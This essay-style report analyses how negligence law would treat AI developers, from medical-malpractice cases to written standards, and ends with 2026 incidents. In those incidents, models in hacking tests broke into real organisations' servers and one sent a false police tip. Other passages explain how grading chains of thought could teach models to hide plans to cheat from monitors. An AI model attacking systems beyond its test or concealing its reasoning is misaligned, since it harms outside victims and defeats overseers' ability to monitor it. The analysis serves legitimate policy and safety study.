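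The best-known American challenge to the rule is the Supreme Court of Washington's decision in *Helling v. Carey* (1974). Barbara Helling had seen the same ophthalmologists since 1959, mostly about her contact lenses. They first tested her eye pressure in 1968, when she was 32, and found glaucoma. She had already lost almost all her peripheral vision, and one of the doctors thought she had had the disease for at least ten years. Experts on both sides agreed that the profession did not require routine pressure tests for patients under 40, because only about 1 in 25,000 of them had glaucoma. The court still held the doctors negligent. It quoted Holmes and Hand, and reasoned that the test was simple, harmless and relatively inexpensive, while the damage from missing the disease was grave and permanent.

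The court did not do Hand's calculation, and the result might have been close. If a test cost $10, finding one case among 25,000 patients would cost $250,000. That could well be worth paying to save someone's sight, but a cost that high doesn't suggest that the whole profession had been obviously careless.

Three judges agreed with the result but were uneasy about the reasoning. Justice Utter thought it illogical to call doctors careless when they had taken every precaution their profession commonly prescribed. He preferred to describe the decision as a form of strict liability, which makes someone pay for harm even if they took all reasonable care. He reasoned that an innocent patient should not have to bear a loss that the doctors could have prevented so easily. The same reasoning would allow a court to make a developer pay for an injury without blaming it for following industry practice.

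The state legislature responded in 1975 with a law on the standard of care for doctors. The original bill referred to the skill and care "practiced" by others in the profession, but the final version referred to the skill, care and learning "possessed" by them. The majority of the Supreme Court of Washington relied on this change in *Gates v. Jensen* (1979). The defendants had possessed the skill to do two simple further tests on a woman at high risk of glaucoma, so a jury could still find them negligent for not doing the tests, whatever other doctors did. Two judges objected that the legislature had plainly meant to restore the old rule. *Helling* remained good law, but even the majority called its rule "limited", and both cases involved cheap and harmless tests for a disease that causes irreversible damage.

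English courts at first deferred more to professional practice, and have since qualified that deference slightly. In *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), a patient suffered fractures during electroconvulsive therapy, which the hospital had given without a muscle relaxant. Doctors disagreed about whether to use one. The judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper, and the hospital won.

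The House of Lords' *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997) concerned a two-year-old boy who suffered catastrophic brain damage after his breathing failed in hospital. Lord Browne-Wilkinson held that a judge can reject a body of professional opinion that is not reasonable or responsible, but he expected this to be rare. He found the medical opinion supporting the defence logical, and the defence won at every level, as Timms Law's *Clinical Negligence* recounts. An English judge can therefore examine the reasons behind a professional opinion, but will normally accept them if they make sense.

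Bryan Choi, a law professor at the University of Colorado, considers whether AI developers should receive similar deference. In a 2024 review for the online journal Jotwell, Rebecca Crootof describes the test in his article "AI Malpractice". Choi argues that degrees, licences and codes of ethics do not explain the exception for doctors, because courts deferred to doctors before medicine became a profession in that sense. He thinks judges defer when they have good reason to distrust a jury's instincts, since the outcome can be terrible even when the defendant did everything right. So he asks whether the work involves substantial uncertainty that calls for discretion, whether some serious harm is statistically unavoidable, and whether the defendants provide an essential service to society even when their customary practices cause harm.

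Choi thought AI development had the first two features. Training a neural network depends partly on judgement that people acquire by trial and error, and even competent work will sometimes produce harmful results. He thought it lacked the third, because AI was not yet an essential service. He concluded that strict liability was the right rule for the time being, and that courts would have to choose a negligence standard once AI became an ordinary part of life. This is hard to reconcile with his essay from the same month, in which he wants fault to be the starting point and suggests that customary care may suit AI better than a single standard of reasonableness because practices are changing so quickly.

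The choice of standard would matter a great deal to a company like OpenAI. Crootof points out that OpenAI published a list of many of its technology's dangers in March 2023, so they were foreseeable, and a jury applying the ordinary standard could find its precautions inadequate. Under the professional standard, OpenAI could credibly reply that it was doing more than most similar companies.

Choi's version of customary care would still put some pressure on developers, because their experts would have to state the industry's customs in court and developers would still be liable for obviously unacceptable practices. But the case for deferring to industry custom is weaker for AI than for medicine in at least one respect. A patient chooses a doctor and usually benefits from the treatment, whereas Hugging Face did not choose to take part in OpenAI's test.

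Courts also do not have to apply the same standard to everything a developer does. As Crootof notes, they sometimes apply the ordinary standard even in medicine, for example when a pharmacist accidentally gives someone the wrong drug. A decision about how to train a model may involve expert judgement like a doctor's, but accidentally leaving a test environment connected to the internet is much more like the pharmacist's mistake.

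Many AI practices have no settled custom. Choi compares the field to ordinary software development, where long efforts to define "reasonable" practice have failed because experts disagree and there is little evidence that any one approach is safer. Under the ordinary standard, this disagreement does not make a developer immune from liability. A jury hears the experts and decides, although it should not expect a developer to have used research that was not yet well established in practice.

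Under the customary standard, a developer would be protected in court if it followed any recognised school of thought. That could be very lenient in an industry with so few companies, because one large company's habits might count as a school, which would let it set its own standard. Choi is fairly hopeful that real agreement will emerge, because the leading developers use similar methods and their community is small.

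### Can a victim sue the whole industry?

When several parties' carelessness contributes to one injury, a court can make them share the loss. The barges in the *Hooper* case were themselves unfit for sea, so the Southern District of New York divided the damages for the lost coal between the barge owner and the tug owner. A court could likewise divide damages between Meta and its contractor Irregular if it found that both should have checked the internet connection that Meta's model used to break into another company.

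It is harder to hold companies liable together when only one of them caused the injury and nobody knows which. The California Supreme Court decided a simple version of this problem in *Summers v. Tice* (1948), where two hunters had carelessly fired in the same direction and a pellet had hit a third man in the eye. The court held both liable unless one could prove that the pellet was not his.

*Hall v. E.I. du Pont de Nemours* (1972) applied similar reasoning to an industry. Blasting caps, which are small detonators, had injured thirteen children in separate accidents across ten states. The families could not identify the makers of the caps, so they sued six manufacturers, almost the entire American industry, and their trade association. They alleged that the companies all put no warnings on individual caps, followed an industry-wide standard on safety features, and left some safety work,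 including labelling decisions, to the association.

Jack Weinstein, a federal judge in New York, refused to dismiss the claims. If the families could show that the companies had jointly controlled the risk, and that one of them had probably made the caps, each company would have to prove that it had not made them. In such a case, the industry's shared practice is part of the evidence against its members. Weinstein thought this approach could be fair to an industry of five or ten producers, but perhaps not to one with a great many small producers.

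The frontier AI industry is small enough for Weinstein's reasoning, but the test failures of 2026 were separate mistakes, which do not amount to joint control of a risk. The case would be much stronger if developers had considered a precaution together, for example through a trade body, and all decided against it.

In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court went further. Judith Sindell's mother had taken DES, a synthetic hormone prescribed to prevent miscarriage, and Sindell alleged that it had caused her tumours many years later. About 200 companies had made the drug, and she could not say which had supplied her mother. The court declined to follow *Hall*, partly because there were so many companies and partly because the government had a large role in setting their safety standards. Instead it allowed her to sue the makers of a substantial share of the market.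 Each would pay its market share of the damages unless it proved that it had not made the drug her mother took. A company with 30% of the market would owe $3 million of a $10 million award.

Market share was a reasonable measure of responsibility for DES because all the companies made it to the same formula. AI models differ in their abilities and safeguards. If a criminal used an unidentified model to steal from someone, a large developer with strong safeguards could have to pay for harm that a smaller, more careless competitor had probably made possible. A court might adjust each developer's share for the strength of its safeguards, but then it would have to judge every developer's precautions, which is the kind of inquiry that market-share liability was supposed to avoid.

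### What would an AI claimant need to show?

Someone suing over a break-in like the one at Hugging Face would not need any of these theories to identify the defendant, because OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible. Other victims may have more trouble. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a woman who may never learn that the criminal who stole her bank details used AI to do it.

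A hacked company might find it harder to show the kind of injury courts require. Courts often dismiss claims for purely economic losses, such as lost profits or goodwill, when nobody has suffered physical injury or property damage. According to Choi, data breaches have become a notable exception. The company would therefore want evidence of damaged systems or stolen data, as well as the cost of its engineers' time.

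Foreseeability should be easier to prove. In May 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues described a hypothetical company whose researchers test a model's abilities by asking it to write a computer worm. The worm escapes the test environment through a weakness in the company's containment and damages millions of machines. They thought it plausible that the company would be liable under existing law. A developer could hardly argue in 2026 that nobody had thought of such an accident.

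The claimant would also have to name a precaution that the developer should have taken, estimate its cost, and show that it would have prevented the harm. The best evidence would be that another developer or a cybersecurity company was already using it. Documents showing that the developer's own staff had proposed it would also be very valuable. Causation was easy to prove in *Hooper* because a captain admitted what he would have done with a working radio. It would also be fairly easy to prove against Anthropic, since checking the internet connection would probably have revealed the mistake. An ordinary check might have missed the software flaw that OpenAI's models exploited, so a claimant might have to show that a second barrier, or somebody watching the test, would have stopped them.

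A developer might also argue that the model's own decisions break the connection between the developer's conduct and the harm. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, imagine a user who asks an AI system for a report on market trends, and a system that creates further AI agents to collect copyrighted material for it. No court can hold the agents liable, and the system's independence makes it hard to trace the harm to any human choice. They propose examining how the system operates, including its safeguards, as evidence of the fault of the people behind it. Choi, however, finds the idea of the model as an independent actor unpersuasive, because the developer probably remains responsible for sending out a volatile system without proper controls. His view seems right at least for hacking tests, in which the developer has deliberately told the model to attack something.

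Few AI cases have gone far enough to settle these questions. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother alleged that her son's dependency on a roleplaying chatbot had led to his suicide. The policy group Fathom reports that the court allowed her negligence claim to proceed because she alleged that the developers had known of the dangers when they released the product. The court did not decide whether the company had taken enough care, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that the vast majority of viable tort claims are settled, which leaves judges few opportunities to say what care they expect. California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack may not provide one either, since Bonta is suing for public nuisance and unfair competition rather than negligence.

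## What changes once a standard is written down?

Most claims settle, so courts may take years to say how much care they expect from AI developers. A legislature, a standards body or a developer can write down a standard sooner. Once a standard is written, a developer will find it much harder to defend itself by arguing that its competitors do the same thing, although parts of that defence still work until those competitors comply with it.

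Suppose a developer tests how well its new model can hack by building a network of dummy servers and telling the model to break into them. Nobody checks whether the network is isolated from the internet, and one machine is still connected. The model finds the connection and breaks into a stranger's server. Three of the developer's four main rivals also run their tests without checking for this.

Without a written standard, the developer can say that most of the industry skips this check, that nobody told it to run the check, and that doing so would have delayed it by a few days. This defense is fairly weak, but a jury would still have to hear experts disagree about what a careful developer would have done.

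Now suppose an industry body had published a rule a year earlier. Under the rule, before any hacking test, someone outside the test team must confirm that the network has no route to the internet and sign a record of the check.

Once a standard is written down, a developer can no longer claim that no standard prohibited the practice, and it has had notice of both the danger and the remedy. It can still argue that the rule did not cover a given test, perhaps because a contractor ran it, but a careful drafter can prevent this by naming who has to check. When one of Meta's models got out of a contractor's test, a rule requiring the developer to check, whoever ran the test, would have settled who was at fault.

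The claim that the practice is normal also loses most of its value as evidence. Before the rule was written, the three rivals' conduct was some evidence of what competent people considered safe, but afterwards it mostly shows that they are breaking the rule too. Similarly, a speed limit stays the same even if most drivers exceed it on an empty road. The rivals' conduct would regain some weight if they had tried the check, found it useless and said why.

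The rule also shortens disputes. The first step is to check whether a signed record exists, which takes an afternoon, whereas experts can argue about reasonable care for weeks. The rule also helps an engineer who thinks the tests are careless, because she can cite it to her manager instead of relying on her own opinion.

Publishing a rule does not, however, relieve competitive pressure. If the check takes three days, a developer that does it alone falls three days behind, but if all five do it, none falls behind. Each developer has to believe the others are complying, so the signed records help only if an outsider can inspect them. Three days is a small loss, so a common rule would matter far more for a precaution like holding back a finished model for several months.

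The claim that someone else would do it anyway applies to dangerous capabilities that several developers are close to reaching, though it never applied to the leak. For these capabilities too, the effect of a standard depends on compliance. If four developers hold back and a fifth does not, the four can still say that the capability is coming, but not that it would come just as soon or from as many places.

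### Breaking a standard and keeping to it

American courts treat breaking a safety standard as strong evidence of negligence, but they rarely accept compliance as a full defence.

The difference is greatest when the standard is a statute. Under the doctrine of negligence per se, breaking a safety law can be enough to show that the defendant took too little care, if legislators meant the law to protect people like the victim from that kind of harm. A driver who causes a crash at night while driving without the headlights the law requires cannot argue that headlights were unnecessary.

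The breach must be connected to the harm. In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), a man practising medicine without a licence had injured a patient, and New York's highest court held that the missing licence did not prove careless treatment. Similarly, publishing a transparency report late would not prove that a developer had been careless about its test network.

A voluntary standard has less force, since a judge will usually let the jury weigh it with the other evidence. It can still do a company a lot of damage. The law firm Crowell & Moring says industry standards are often highly persuasive evidence of how much care a trade association's members owed.

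Following a standard protects a company less because most standards are minimums written for ordinary cases. Suppose the developer in the example had checked its network and signed the record, but its engineers knew from earlier tests that the model could find unknown flaws in software. The rule covered only open connections, and the engineers knew of another way out. The developer would have followed the rule and still been careless. OpenAI's models got out in 2026 through an unknown software flaw.

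A recent case against Tesla shows how little a standard may help a defendant. *Benavides v. Tesla* concerned a fatal crash involving the company's driver-assistance system. As Hurwitz and Lu (2026), in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, recount, Tesla wanted to cite an engineering standard that classifies levels of driving automation, to show that its system required the driver's full attention. The plaintiffs tried to keep the standard out of the trial, but the judge allowed it. The jury ordered Tesla to pay more than $240 million anyway. (The standard defines terms and does not certify any car as safe, so Tesla was asking it to do only a modest job.)

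Pennsylvania is stricter still. In a strict liability suit there over a dangerously designed product, the manufacturer may not tell the jury that it met industry standards or government regulations. The state's supreme court confirmed this in 2023, reasoning that such evidence concerns the manufacturer's conduct, when the only issue is the product.

A company gets a full defence mainly when lawmakers choose to provide one. Michigan, for example, once gave the makers of federally approved drugs almost complete protection. Congress can also displace state injury claims, as it has for some medical devices, but Hurwitz and Lu stress that courts rarely infer that it has done so merely because detailed regulation exists.

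### How much weight will the first AI standards carry?

Hurwitz and Lu, writing in the *Columbia Science and Technology Law Review*, expect American courts to use early AI standards as evidence rather than as safe harbours, which shield a company from liability if it meets a stated standard. Their main reason is that governments and companies are writing AI standards before most of the accidents have happened, so a judge has less reason to assume that the standards reflect experience. Railway accidents, by contrast, led to lawsuits long before they led to codes. An association of car builders then worked out technical standards for couplers and brakes, Congress later made such standards law, and courts came to treat them as a minimum. By that time the standards reflected decades of experience.

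The survey covers 107 reported cases that discuss industry standards, a collection the paper describes as too small and too mixed for statistical conclusions. The paper also discloses that ChatGPT drafted the survey's findings from an outline and case summaries, and that an author then revised the draft. The details therefore deserve some caution. But the central finding, that compliance almost never decides a case and breach seldom does so alone, fits what Holmes and Hand wrote long before.

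The first AI standards may matter most in disputes between expert witnesses. A plaintiff's expert can use a standard to explain what a competent test looks like, which is more persuasive than a personal opinion. The developer's expert may cite a different standard, or argue that the first one applies to companies that deploy models, not those that train them. Judges may also limit how a lawyer presents a standard, because jurors can easily mistake an official-looking document for the law.

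The date of a standard will also cause problems. Hurwitz and Lu found courts reluctant to accept a later standard as proof of what an industry knew earlier, but more willing to accept it as proof that a precaution had been feasible. If the rule about sealed networks came out a month after the break-in, the victim could not use it to show that the developer had notice, but might still use it to show that the check was practical.

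Kierans and colleagues think that voluntary standards already have more legal force than developers assume. Their main example is the voluntary framework for managing AI risks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's guidance on generative AI suggests that organisations should have a plan for halting the development or deployment of a system that poses unacceptable risk. NIST consulted widely and has a reputation for fairness, so a court would probably consider this suggestion reasonable. Based on evidence from 2024, many frontier developers did not appear to have such a plan. Courts care more about reasonable practice than common practice, as in the tugboat case, so Kierans and colleagues conclude that many developers already seem to be in breach of their duty of care.

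The first half of this argument is persuasive. A developer that has publicly warned of catastrophe will struggle to convince a jury that planning for one would have been excessive, and pointing out that its rivals had no plan either will help little.

The conclusion goes too far, though. NIST tells organisations to apply its framework as suits their needs and resources, so leaving out one of its many suggested actions is not clearly a breach of anything. Kierans and colleagues write that the companies had committed to following NIST's standards, but the 2023 White House commitment they quote is much looser. It names the framework only as an example of a forum or mechanism for developing and adopting shared standards. And if a jury can find under the tugboat rule that a whole industry does too little, it can also find that a government agency recommended more than reasonable care required.

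The paper says that a company without a plan would be liable for any damage that followed. A victim would still have to prove that a plan would have prevented the harm. In the example of the leaky network, a plan for halting a dangerous system would have helped only if somebody watching the test had noticed what the model was doing.

The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because Kierans and colleagues also accept that voluntary standards do not automatically bind courts. They still disagree about how much weight a new standard deserves, which probably depends on its subject. Cybersecurity companies have years of experience sealing networks, and after 2026 AI developers have a record of accidents as well, but nobody has much experience deciding when to halt a frontier model. A standard on sealed networks would therefore deserve more weight in court than a general framework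 for managing AI risk, even if both were equally new.

### A company's own promise

A developer can also create a written standard for itself by publishing a promise. If it breaks the promise, it may have deceived its customers, and then it hardly matters what other companies do.

The Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices in the United States. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces it, asks whether a statement or omission was likely to mislead people acting reasonably, and whether it was material, meaning likely to affect their choices. It does not have to prove that the company intended to deceive. Many states have similar laws.

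Suppose the developer's safety framework had stated, "We confirm that every test network is sealed before we use it." The Commission would need to show that this was untrue and that it mattered to customers, but not that checking was reasonable, that the check was worth its cost, or that any rival did better. The developer couldn't object that the standard was too high, because it chose the standard itself.

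The Commission has long brought such cases over privacy. It accused Facebook of telling users they could keep information private and then sharing it, and Facebook settled the charges in 2012 by accepting an order. In 2019 the company agreed to pay $5 billion to settle claims that it had violated that order. A first offence under the federal act usually costs a company far less, and often leads only to an order to change its practices.

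Hurwitz and Lu note that when a company advertises that it complies with a shared standard, plaintiffs can use the standard to test whether the advertisement is true. A developer that claimed to follow the rule about sealed networks but had no signed records would have trouble defending that claim, even if the rule was voluntary.

Deception law has gaps as a safety measure. It protects people who might have relied on the statement, but the owner of the hacked server may never have read the developer's safety framework. That owner would normally sue for negligence and use the broken promise as evidence. Hurwitz and Lu explain that courts do not usually find that a promise to follow a safety policy creates a new duty to outsiders, unless somebody relied on it or it increased the danger. Materiality may also be hard to prove. A bank choosing an AI supplier may care how the supplier tests its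 models, but someone asking for a recipe probably doesn't.

The larger problem is that a company can avoid breaking promises by promising less. A cautious lawyer would change "we confirm" to "we aim to confirm", or add that the promise applies only while competitors do the same. These changes wouldn't deceive a careful reader, but they wouldn't make the network any safer either. California's SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, but it lets them choose much of what they promise in it.

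### Who answers for a standard that is too weak?

A weak standard can be worse than none if companies do only what it requires and courts accept that as enough. One example is blood banks, which had to decide in the early 1980s how to respond to evidence that transfusions could transmit AIDS.

The California Court of Appeal (1993) repeated a 1992 rule that treated blood banks like doctors. A patient infected through a transfusion had to show that the blood bank had taken less care than other blood banks ordinarily took. If no blood bank tested for signs of the disease, none was negligent for failing to test.

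Someone harmed by an industry's practices can also sue whoever set its standards, as William Snyder did in New Jersey. He had open-heart surgery in August 1984 and contracted HIV from donated platelets. No direct test for the virus was in use yet, but blood banks could have used a surrogate test, such as one for hepatitis B antibodies, which many people with HIV also had. A task force of the Centers for Disease Control, the federal public health agency, had recommended surrogate testing at a meeting in January 1983. The American Association of Blood Banks opposed it, arguing that it was unnecessary, cost too much and would make blood banks reject too much blood.

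The association could not make law, but its standards had nearly the same effect. It inspected and accredited its members, and New Jersey accepted its inspections in place of the state's own. The director of the blood bank that supplied Snyder's platelets called the standards "basically the Bible" of the centre. He and the medical director testified that they would have tested if the association had recommended it. Their testimony helped connect the association's decision not to recommend testing to Snyder's infection.

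The jury found the association negligent for not recommending surrogate testing and held it responsible for 30% of the $1.35 million in damages, or $405,000. A majority of the New Jersey Supreme Court upheld the verdict in *Snyder v. American Association of Blood Banks* (1996), holding that the association owed patients a duty of care because it dominated the industry's standards and could have foreseen the danger. The association asked for the kind of protection that government bodies receive. The court refused because no statute had created the association, it did not answer to the public, and its members had a large financial interest in its decisions. Justice Garibaldi dissented because she thought the association was doing something close to a government's job and should be liable only if it had failed to act in good faith.

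California reached the opposite result three years later in a similar case, *N.N.V. v. American Assn. of Blood Banks* (1999). A child had developed AIDS after a transfusion in December 1984, and the California Court of Appeal held that the same association owed the child no duty, as Brown and Baird reported in *Bad Blood* (2000). This left a serious gap in California, because a blood bank could defend itself by pointing to what other blood banks did, while the association whose recommendations shaped their practice owed the patient no duty. The state's courts had not always been so lenient. An opinion in *N.N.V.* discusses a 1994 decision that a plumbing standards association did owe consumers a duty.

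New Jersey's approach is fairer to victims, but it makes setting standards riskier. Crowell & Moring reports that NSPI, a trade association for the swimming pool industry, sought bankruptcy protection partly because of lawsuits over whether its safety standards were adequate. An AI standards body with the same worry might write vague standards or avoid difficult subjects. *Snyder* is somewhat reassuring, because the decision depended heavily on the blood banks' association being dominant and its members following its recommendations. A small body whose advice developers often ignore would be much harder to sue. If the leading developers followed a single body and it rejected a cheap precaution that public experts had recommended, it would be in a position much like that of the blood banks' association.

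### Should meeting a standard bring immunity?

Lawmakers can also deliberately turn a standard into a ceiling. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes a safe harbour for developers that submit to private regulators. A government commission would license several of these regulators, which would write technical standards and audit developers once a year. Joining would be voluntary, and certified developers would be immune from tort claims over harm that other people caused by misusing their models.

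Dean Ball compares AI with electricity and telephones. Victims of telephone fraud cannot sue the telephone company, and he thinks making a developer pay for everything people do with a general-purpose intelligence would be equally unworkable. He also worries that judges and juries without expertise would write the first standards if no one else did, in whatever order the cases arrived.

His shield would not protect a developer from liability if a model escaped the developer's own secure environment, or if the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It would also leave consumer protection law in place, so a broken promise could still count as deceptive.

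A criminal might use a certified developer's model to empty people's bank accounts when a rival developer already had a cheap filter that would have stopped him. At present, the rival's filter would help a victim prove negligence. Under Ball's proposal, the victim would have no negligence claim for ordinary carelessness, only for an extreme failure. If the private regulator's standards did not mention filters, the developer would have little legal reason to add one.

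Ball anticipates that developers may choose the most lenient regulator. To deter this, the commission could revoke a negligent regulator's licence, which would remove the protection from every developer that regulator had certified. Each developer would then have a reason to avoid a regulator that was lax with the others. But if four of the five leading developers had chosen the same regulator, revoking its licence would expose all four to lawsuits at once, and a commission might hesitate to do that. Ball calls revocation a blunt instrument, for use only after serious misconduct.

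Ball suggests a softer version in which the immunity could cover only harms below some threshold, such as $500 million of property damage. Above it, courts might presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care and let the victim prove otherwise. Victims already have to prove negligence, so this presumption might change less than it seems to. Kierans and colleagues prefer to cap the liability of certified developers, following the 1957 law that limits what American nuclear operators pay for accidents. A developer would still pay damages up to the cap, which gives it some reason to do more than the standard requires. As they acknowledge, the cap would not limit the harm itself, so someone else would have to bear the rest.

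Any of these schemes would also have to settle whether victims could sue the private regulator. The New Jersey court denied the blood banks' association special protection partly because the association had no public mandate. The government would license and regularly audit Ball's regulators, so they would have a better argument for protection. If a court accepted that argument, someone harmed by a certified model might be unable to collect damages from either the developer or the regulator that approved its safeguards.

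## Who was held responsible when several developers made the same mistakes in 2026?

Two episodes in 2026 show how people divide the blame when several developers share a fault and no court has yet ruled on it. In the first, Anthropic and OpenAI each found that their training had accidentally graded their models' chains of thought. This harmed no one outside the companies, and the criticism came mainly from specialists. In the second, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta broke into other organisations' computers during tests of their hacking skills. The break-ins led to inquiries in Washington and Brussels and to new federal guidance.

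### Graders that could read the reasoning

Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning. A model attempts a task many times, a grader (often another model) scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour that scored well more likely. The grader should normally see only the model's actions and answer. If it can also read the chain of thought, a model that writes down its plan to cheat may score worse than one that cheats without writing the plan down. The model can then raise its score by not cheating or, more dangerously, by leaving the plan out of its reasoning.

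Anthropic let graders see its models' reasoning during training three times. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, describes the incidents. With Claude Opus 4, the company seems not to have decided clearly whether to keep the reasoning from graders. With Opus 4.6, a technical error exposed the reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training. Another error exposed it in about 8% of episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 because nobody noticed it for a long time.

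Anthropic reported all of this itself, in the documents it publishes about its models. Redwood thanked it for doing so but still blamed it for the errors, mainly because it thought Anthropic should have reworked its procedures after the first technical error to prevent another leak of the same kind. Redwood thought that someone who read 100 random samples of what the graders received would probably have caught the 8% error, provided they knew what to look for. If 8% of episodes are faulty, the chance that 100 random episodes include no faulty ones is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,000. The same check would have missed the smaller error about 99 times in 100, so that error is easier to forgive.

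Redwood did not think the errors were typical of Anthropic's safety work, because Anthropic was not relying much on chains of thought to argue that its models were safe. Redwood was more worried about future models, where a similar mistake could be catastrophic.

Anthropic gave its own explanation on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It had been producing training environments faster than its systems could vet them, and it traced the leak to several misconfigurations. In April it froze all changes to these environments for about a month and rebuilt the system that ran them. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments for various faults. A company that could stop changes for a month could also have spent the couple of person-weeks that Redwood thinks a decent check would have taken. Anthropic did not claim otherwise, and it did not blame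 competition for the leak.

OpenAI had also exposed the chains of thought of some recent models to graders during training, although Redwood had earlier complimented the company for apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of training. OpenAI discovered the problem after building a system to detect such leaks automatically and running it over past training. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader had scored 1.5% of trajectories, which are complete attempts at a task. That figure is hard to compare with Anthropic's 8% because OpenAI did not make clear how much of the model's training the figure covers.

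OpenAI showed Redwood Research a draft of its findings and added information Redwood requested. OpenAI argued that the leak had probably done little damage. Access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the grader's scores, and a measure of how well people can monitor the models' reasoning stayed fairly constant during the affected training. Redwood's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agreed, and estimated that this evidence removed 80% of the extra concern the leak would otherwise have caused about deploying the models.

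Rare events remain a concern. Suppose a model mentioned a dangerous goal in 0.1% of the trajectories that the grader scored, and the grader marked it down only in those cases. This would affect 1.5% × 0.1% of all trajectories, or 15 per million, which is too few to show up in either of OpenAI's measurements. (The review's figure is ten times as high because of an arithmetic error.) Frontier training is so extensive that even this might be enough to teach the model to stop mentioning the goal. The reviewer put the chance that the leak had suppressed something of this sort at perhaps 3%. Outsiders cannot work out the chance themselves because OpenAI keeps the scale of its training secret for commercial reasons. Competition probably had little to do with the mistake, but it limited how far outsiders could check the damage.

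OpenAI's discovery makes Anthropic's mistake look less unusual but does little to excuse it. After several leaks at two companies, a careful developer should expect one, and OpenAI's detector is good evidence that developers can search for leaks automatically. Redwood did not treat either company's mistake as an excuse for the other's. When it reviewed OpenAI's evidence, it quoted its earlier warning to Anthropic and applied that warning to AI companies in general.

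Neither company seems to have broken a shared standard, because none appears to have covered the practice. The closest proposal to a norm since then is Redwood's suggestion that developers let outsiders judge whether they have enough evidence for their claims about risk, as METR did when it reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage. Redwood would like to do some of this reviewing itself. A rule that banned only the leak might achieve little, because developers also train new models on the outputs of earlier, flawed ones, and training a model's answers can change its reasoning too. Redwood thinks these effects may matter more than the small amount of accidental grading at OpenAI, and it warns activists and company staff against focusing too much on the leak. It would probably be better to require developers to measure whether a model's reasoning still reveals its intentions, whatever might have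 changed it, and to publish the result.

### From three break-ins to four

Anthropic began searching its own test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had attacked Hugging Face. By 24 July it had found three incidents. It informed Irregular, the firm whose evaluation environments it had been using, and contacted the victims on 27 July. Neither of the two organisations it managed to reach had noticed anything.

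Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, covers 141,006 runs, each a single attempt at a test. Six runs led to break-ins. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four of them, so Anthropic counted those four as one incident. Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model each caused one incident.

The count later rose to four incidents in seven runs, all in tests that the same partner had built. Anthropic had used an automated search to find the relevant runs quickly, and the search had missed some. The company found them in August while gathering transcripts for METR to examine. They included a break-in by an early version of Opus 4.6 in January, three months before the earliest incident in the first report. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million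 that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious.

Anthropic's four incidents are only part of the story, and they are easy to confuse with the others that came to light that summer.

| Incident | Whose evaluation environment | How the models reached the internet | First public account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's four incidents | Irregular's | An open connection that should have been closed | Anthropic, 30 July (the fourth later) |
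| Meta's incident | Irregular's | The same | Meta, early August |
| OpenAI's incident at Irregular | Irregular's | The same | OpenAI, 4 August |
| OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face | OpenAI's own | The models broke out | Hugging Face, 16 July; OpenAI named itself on 21 July |
| Tests by the UK AI Security Institute | The institute's | The institute allowed access on purpose | Early August |

More incidents followed in the autumn. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* mentions that Anthropic's models tried to access government sites in October, and that one of them sent a false homicide tip to the police in Philadelphia.

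### One open connection, three customers

On 29 July, two days after hearing from Anthropic, Irregular told OpenAI that one of its models had exploited a real website during a test. According to OpenAI (2026), the exercise's fictional target happened to share its name with a real domain, and a misconfiguration had left the environment online. Meta also reported a break-in at Irregular.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes the coincidence of names to "human oversight". The firm maintains that its customers' later disclosures were not materially separate incidents, because they all concerned the issue Anthropic had described first, which came from a single test scenario. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident". The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over 'spin' in AI hacking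 postmortem* adds that the firm never gave a total.

Woodward is right about this. Irregular's account may well fit the cases at Meta and OpenAI, as well as the four runs in which Opus 4.7 attacked one company. But Anthropic's first three incidents took place in three different fictional scenarios, only one of which involved the unlucky name. Their common factor was that the environment was online when everyone believed it was offline.

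Three leading developers tested models' hacking skills with an open connection to the internet. They had all used the same supplier, and apparently none of them knew about the connection, so none of them had judged it safe. This weakens any argument that the practice was acceptable because it was common in the industry.

Irregular bears a large share of the blame, because it built the environments and sold its expertise in building them. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy described keeping models offline during such tests as a matter of "basic control measures", according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). Cost is a poor excuse, since Irregular could presumably have afforded to have an engineer test a connection. ComplexDiscovery reports that the company raised $80 million in September 2025.

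Irregular has a better excuse for not noticing the break-ins. It says they occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, and that ordinary monitoring software helps little when every model in the test is supposed to be attacking something. Anthropic's first figures are consistent with this, since six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500. But the rarity of the break-ins does not explain why nobody noticed the connection, which could have been found before the first run began.

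Irregular also says it usually has to complete a set of tests within 48 to 72 hours. It does not say that it skipped any checks for this reason, or who sets the deadline. But the tests come shortly before a release, and Irregular's customers are competing with each other. If they left Irregular too little time to check its own test environment, they are partly responsible for what it missed.

### What the developers could have done

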